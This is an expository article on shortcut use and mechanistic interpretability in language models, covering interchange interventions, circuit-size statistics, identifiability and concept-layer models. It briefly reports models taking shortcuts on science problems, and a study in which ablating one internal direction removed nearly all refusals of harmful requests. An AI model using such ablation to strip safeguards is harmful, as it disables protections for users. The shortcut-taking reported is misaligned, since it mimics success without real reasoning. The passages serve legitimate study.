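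In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models' consistency on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%. All five could solve at least one prompt in every group, so they did not fail because they lacked the ability entirely.

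Part of this drop would occur even without shortcuts. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try, and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so many failures may start with misreading the picture.

The scores also don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and if such a failure would seem absurd to people. The results do show that a model's success on one easy question is not enough to predict its success on close variants.

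### Competence alongside shortcuts

Large language models rely on the overlap rule less than BERT did, but they can still use shortcuts. How much of the improvement comes from scale is unclear, because larger models usually differ in their training data and methods too. In the OLMo comparison, where the data were the same, the larger model was more accurate but retained no less of its accuracy on damaged MNLI pairs. Newer versions of models often take fewer shortcuts on science problems. Using a fixed judge for each family, Ren and colleagues found that the share of solutions flagged for shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three versions of GPT. Across four versions of Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2% in the newest.

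The evidence best supports the view that large language models are competent but also use shortcuts. Models that draw inferences without cues can also exploit cues when they lack the information they need. Some recent models are still internally sensitive to shared words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that the internal values for a sentence are often closer to those for a sentence with similar words but a different meaning than to those for a paraphrase.

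Neither result shows which method a model uses when a sentence is intact and both methods are available. Researchers could test this with pairs in which the cue and the inference conflict, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with RoBERTa. For example, "The bridge has stayed open since it was built" entails "The bridge has never closed", although "never" usually signals a contradiction in MNLI. If a model made more mistakes on such pairs than on equally difficult ones without the misleading word, the cue would be affecting its answers even when the model had all the information it needed for the inference.

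## 2025 to 2026: what tests of the mechanism can establish

Pairs in which a cue conflicts with the right inference would show more about how a large language model reaches its answers, but they would still test only the answers. Some researchers argue that experiments must also examine the mechanism, the internal process that turns an input into an output.

### The argument and its weak point

The argument has three premises:

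1. Models with equal scores can have different mechanisms.
2. A model's mechanism determines its answers to inputs that the benchmark leaves out.
3. Tests of a model's answers cannot reveal its mechanism.

The conclusion is that anyone who wants to know how a model will behave on other inputs has to test the mechanism itself.

The 100 BERT runs support the first premise, and the second is true of any computer program. The third is too strong, because if two models differ on some input, a behavioural test that includes this input will reveal the difference, as HANS did for BERT. Only models that give the same answer to every possible input require an experiment on their internals to tell them apart. For such models the conclusion does not follow, because knowing which mechanism a model has would not help anyone predict its answers.

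The usual reply is that nobody can list the inputs that matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words. If a model fails on one input in a million, a random test needs about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including a failure. McCoy and colleagues found failures with far fewer inputs in HANS because they had guessed where to look. So the third premise should be only that a realistic behavioural test can miss differences that matter.

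This weaker premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't yet favour internal experiments, because they also use a limited number of inputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models whose weights are public. An internal experiment has an advantage when it finds a difference using inputs that researchers already have. For example, Juneja and colleagues found the clusters of BERT models using MNLI pairs alone, and a model's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on HANS.

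Identical behaviour seems to be all a user needs from a fixed model that people use only for its answers. Breiman judged models by their predictions, and nobody who uses the overlap rule would care whether the program checks words one by one or makes alphabetical lists first. Identical behaviour seems less adequate when somebody may later change the model. A study by He and colleagues examined five language models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. When they removed a single direction, a particular combination of internal values, each model refused at most 1.4% of the requests. The original refusal rates did not reveal this weakness, which matters if other people can edit the weights.

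### Swapping internal values

The main tool for testing a mechanism is the interchange intervention, which replaces some of a model's internal values with those from another input. For example, two programs could add three numbers in different ways. Program A adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. Program B adds the last two, stores the result, and then adds the first. They give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

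To test whether a program stores the sum of the first two numbers, we can do the following:

1. Run the program on a base input, such as 1, 2, 3. Both programs return 6.
2. Run it on a donor input, such as 4, 0, 7, and record the stored value. This is 4 in program A and 7 in program B.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the stored value with the donor's and let the program finish. Program A returns 4 + 3 = 7, and program B returns 1 + 7 = 8.
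4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the stored value is the sum of the first two numbers, the program should return 7, so program A passes and program B fails.

The inputs still matter. With 4, 5, 6 as the donor, both programs return 12, and the experiment can't tell them apart.

Researchers first have to find where a neural network might store a value. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) compared BERT with a simple algorithm that stores the relation between two words and uses it to decide on entailment. The researchers considered 36 places in the network, ran a random selection of interventions, and chose the most promising place. Swapping BERT's values there had the same effects as swapping the stored relation in the algorithm, but only within four subsets of 37 to 98 examples. The researchers had searched for subsets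 where the two agreed, so the result shows that BERT followed the algorithm on part of the data, but not what it did on the rest.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues used the method from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) to measure the size of circuits. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to determine whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 networks classified all 64 possible six-digit sequences correctly.

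Suppose the network reads the base digits 100 and, in a separate run, the donor digits 110. The researchers replace the values of some hidden units in the base run with those from the donor run, then let the network read 010. Without the replacement, the network answers "even", because 100010 contains two ones. If the replaced units carry the parity of the running count of ones (whether it is odd or even), the network should now answer "odd", as it would for 110010, which contains three ones.

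They repeated this for all 512 combinations of base, donor and final digits. The circuit size is the smallest number of units whose replacement gives the predicted answer in more than a chosen share, τ, of cases. At τ = 90%, the circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. This threshold is less strict than it sounds because the base and donor digits have the same parity in half of the combinations, so the predicted answer is the one the network would have given anyway. A set of units can pass if it changes the answer in just over 80% of the other cases.

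Since the networks agree on every six-digit sequence, they are candidates for grade (c), in which models give the same answers but compute them differently. But they differ less than the Clock and the Pizza do. In every network, the circuit carries the parity so far, and only the number of units that carry it varies. Somebody who wants to know the algorithm could reasonably call all 30 mechanisms the same, but editing a network would require knowing which units to change.

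The language-model experiments used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one base sentence, Mary and John are at a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". In the donor sentence, Mary gives the drink, so the next word should be "John". The researchers took some attention heads (components that bring in information from other words) and replaced their outputs at the last word of the base sentence with their outputs from the donor sentence. The intervention succeeded if the model then scored "John" higher than "Mary".

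They did this with the original GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The table shows the highest success rate for any set of one, two, three or four heads from the 14 most influential, and the resulting circuit size at two thresholds.

| Model | One head | Two | Three | Four | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
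|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 2 | 2 |

At a threshold of 90%, all five seed models have circuits of two heads. At 95%, two of them need three heads, and at 98%, all five do. Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% would add a head to the circuits of GPT-2 small, seed 49 and seed 343. Circuit size can also change during training without any visible change in accuracy. Over the second half of seed 21's training, its circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back, because the success rate of its best pair of heads moved between 93.7% and 96.3%. The model's accuracy stayed between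 98.5% and 99.2%.

The success rates are therefore more informative than the sizes. Seeds 49 and 81 have the same size at 90%, but the success rates of their best pairs differ by seven points, while seeds 21 and 777 are hard to tell apart. The positions of the heads also suggest that the seed models work in similar ways. In all five, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting the first layer as 0. The heads' numbers within a layer differ, but the numbering is arbitrary because reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change what it computes.

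### What it costs to establish a claim

He and colleagues also worked out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. They consider procedures that collect results until the evidence is strong enough and then assert the claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting a claim that is false. The cost depends on the information distance D*, which measures how much evidence an average trial gives against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false:

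D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ ranges over mechanisms for which the claim is false. The sum is over the available experiments a, and wₐ is the share of trials given to each. Pₐ gives the probabilities of an experiment's possible results, and KL measures how strongly those results favour θ over θ′ on average. The experimenter chooses the shares wₐ to make the hardest alternative as easy as possible to rule out.

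Any procedure that is certain to assert a true claim eventually needs at least this many trials on average:

log(1/α) / D*

The logarithm is natural. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is 3.00 / 0.01, or about 300 interventions. If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough.

For the claim that some small set of components succeeds more often than τ, the distance depends only on the best set's true success rate μ:

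D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

For a set that succeeds 94% of the time, tested against a threshold of 90%, D* is 0.0102 and the minimum number of interventions is 293. The next table compares this minimum with the median number the procedure needed in simulated tests of one recurrent network.

| Success rate above the threshold by | Minimum | Median needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
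| 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Each time the gap halves, the number of interventions needed roughly quadruples. The procedure needs more than the minimum partly because it also has to find a good set among 42 candidates. In the GPT-2 models, showing that two heads are enough at the 90% threshold took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 43,756 for seed 49, so a claim that is equally true of two models can take about a hundred times as many interventions to establish in one of them.

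The case D* = 0 formalises the argument for looking inside a system. He and colleagues constructed two small noisy systems, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities two steps after each input. Behavioural trials at that delay cannot distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The systems also differ in integrated information, which one disputed theory identifies with consciousness, so for someone who accepts that theory, the internal difference matters even when behaviour is identical. The outputs match only at the chosen delay, so a longer behavioural test might still distinguish the systems.

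### Audits of larger models

The researchers then tested claims about seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital, and answering simple multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of attention heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. They then registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough at a threshold of 90%", along with how much testing they expected each claim to need, and tested the claims on newly drawn sentences.

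Of the 223 claims they tested, 220 passed, each after between 32 and 45,329 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of these. The other three claims concerned the smallest model at a threshold of 98%. Its best sets succeeded about 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, so the claims were probably true, but 200,000 interventions were not enough to confirm such small margins above the threshold.

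The 220 successes are weak evidence of how often claims about circuits are true in general, because the researchers registered only claims that the pilot had already supported. Better evidence for the method comes from claims they knew to be false, none of which passed in 3,600 tests on the GPT-2 models. The usual practice is to estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. Under that practice, claims that were false by half a point passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still passed 16% of the time with 2,000.

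Showing that no smaller circuit exists is harder, because it means ruling out every smaller set of heads. Ruling out all pairs took about 110,000 to 330,000 interventions per model. With both kinds of result, the researchers established the exact circuit size at 90% for six of the 16 combinations of model and task. In the Qwen2.5 family, recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-weight model, but exactly three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models. All three models choose the right capital over the wrong one at least 99.9% of the time.

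These guarantees hold only for sentences the researchers' templates can produce. The task with names uses 12 templates, so it has the same limitation as HANS. A circuit that carries the answer in "John gave a drink to" may not carry it in a long conversation, and more interventions on the same templates would not reveal this.

### Many explanations of one network

Each claim that passed was that some set of heads is enough, which can be true of several sets at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether a network's behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

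Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and running what remained. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, consistent with its values. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average.

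More than one reading can fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count values above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. It computes AND if we raise the cut-off to 1.5. Both readings describe the neuron's values correctly, and those values give us no basis for choosing between the cut-offs.

More than one explanation of the same network can pass every interchange intervention. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and these require different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tested both algorithms on the same network and found places where each one passed every intervention. Together, the two algorithms matched the network perfectly in 159 ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from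 38 to about 910,000, although training a network on several operations at once reduced the number.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because explanations count as different even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The task is also tiny, with only two binary inputs. But the problem also appeared in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. In the XOR experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

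The GPT-2 results are more encouraging because, in each seed model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of attention heads was enough at a 90% threshold. A precise question about a particular kind of component can therefore have a unique answer, even if the broader question of which algorithm the network uses does not.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that give identical predictions. The pragmatic reply is a good defence of using circuits as tools, but it doesn't help someone who wants to show that two networks work differently. Finding a different explanation for each network proves little if both explanations would have fitted either one.

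### When different circuits are different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for a way to decide such cases. They tested five Pythia language models on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". For each model, they extracted a circuit three times for each of five word sets, four with words of different frequencies and one with a mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

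Most of the difference in connections between circuits for different word frequencies came from the extraction procedure, which removes connections one at a time and can keep different routes for the same information on different runs. In the largest model, the circuits looked specialised because those for rare words were larger than those for common words, and two circuits for different frequencies shared only 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits extracted for the same frequency shared only 39%.

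The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. They took the connections shared by all the circuits and added those found only for one frequency. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other frequencies was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original frequency. They also replaced internal values for words of one frequency with values for words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both words had the same frequency.

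A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six models where removing components had confirmed that these two rules used different parts of the network, the same tests found differences in both the circuits' connections and what the circuits computed.

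This makes it unlikely that the copying task uses a separate mechanism for each frequency, although the experiment could miss effects smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. It also couldn't detect differences in how individual components process features. Transfer was not always complete. In the largest model, circuits for common words were right on 72% of sequences of rare words, while circuits for rare words were right on 92% of sequences of common words. The researchers attribute the difference to the circuits for rare words being larger.

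These comparisons are within one model. Comparing two models is harder because separately trained networks can store the same information in different arrangements, so swapping internal values between them could fail even if they use the same algorithm. Brown and colleagues could join the layers of different BERTs because they all started from the same pretrained weights. For the GPT-2 models with different seeds, researchers would first have to translate one model's internal values into the other's, and a flexible translation might hide a real difference.

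### Circuits that stay the same

If the choice of examples changes which circuit researchers find, they can keep only the parts that don't change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete a random share of the examples, extract a circuit from the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. Their final circuit contains only the components that appear in nearly every extraction. They prove that these components would remain if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, with 99.9% confidence:

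r = ⌊log(1.5 − t) / log p⌋

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, t is the required share of extractions, and the brackets mean rounding down. With the paper's usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and t = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers one change. With the same t, a guarantee for 59 changes requires deleting about 99% of the examples each time, which is practical only with a large dataset.

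On the task with names, the stable circuit for GPT-2 had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar without a formal guarantee. In all but the smallest Pythia model, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

The results for images are harder to interpret. Stable circuits for recognising a class, such as crocodiles, were right on 95% of ordinary photographs, compared with 83% for the usual circuits and 78% for the whole network. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the figures were 94%, 60% and 7%. But the test for each circuit used only pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Also, a circuit that is right where the whole network is wrong can't fully explain the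 network's answers.

The guarantee addresses the complaint that circuits are unstable, but not the complaint that they are not unique, because another extraction method could find a different circuit that is equally stable.

### Choosing the mechanism during training

Another approach is to decide on part of the mechanism before training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposed doing this by using interchange interventions as a training objective. BERT had reached about 90% accuracy on an artificial inference dataset, with pairs such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat bread". Interventions had shown that BERT only partly represented the relation between matching phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread". The researchers expected BERT to solve the task perfectly if training taught it to represent this relation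 fully.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply a related idea to general text. They argue from the Rashomon effect that explaining a model after training is unreliable, because an equally accurate model from another run might have a different explanation. Their model, Steerling-8B, therefore has a layer just before the output that represents concepts with human-readable labels. The score for each possible next word y is a sum:

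score(y) = Σ contribution of each concept + remainder

In an invented example, the word "goal" has a score of 3.0, to which the concept "sport" contributes 2.1, "crowds" 0.4 and the remainder 0.5. Removing "sport" at this layer lowers the score to exactly 0.9. Finding this out doesn't require searching for a circuit. Another training run would have the same list of concepts, though their contributions might differ.

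To train this layer, the team created a library of more than 33,000 concepts and an automatic system that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the amount of computation differs too. In controlled comparisons with and without the layer, the researchers found that it reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

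The concept layer fixes only the last step of the mechanism. Madsen and colleagues do not claim to make the whole model understandable, and they say that a concept can carry hidden information, as when a value labelled "sport" might also encode gender. The layers that calculate the concepts are an ordinary network, and different seeds could still lead them to use different cues.

The same would be true of an inference model with a built-in value for who did what to whom. Its answer might depend entirely on that value, as the designers intended, but the earlier layers might have computed the value from word overlap. Researchers could check for this by swapping "the doctor" and "the lawyer" in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and seeing whether the value changes.
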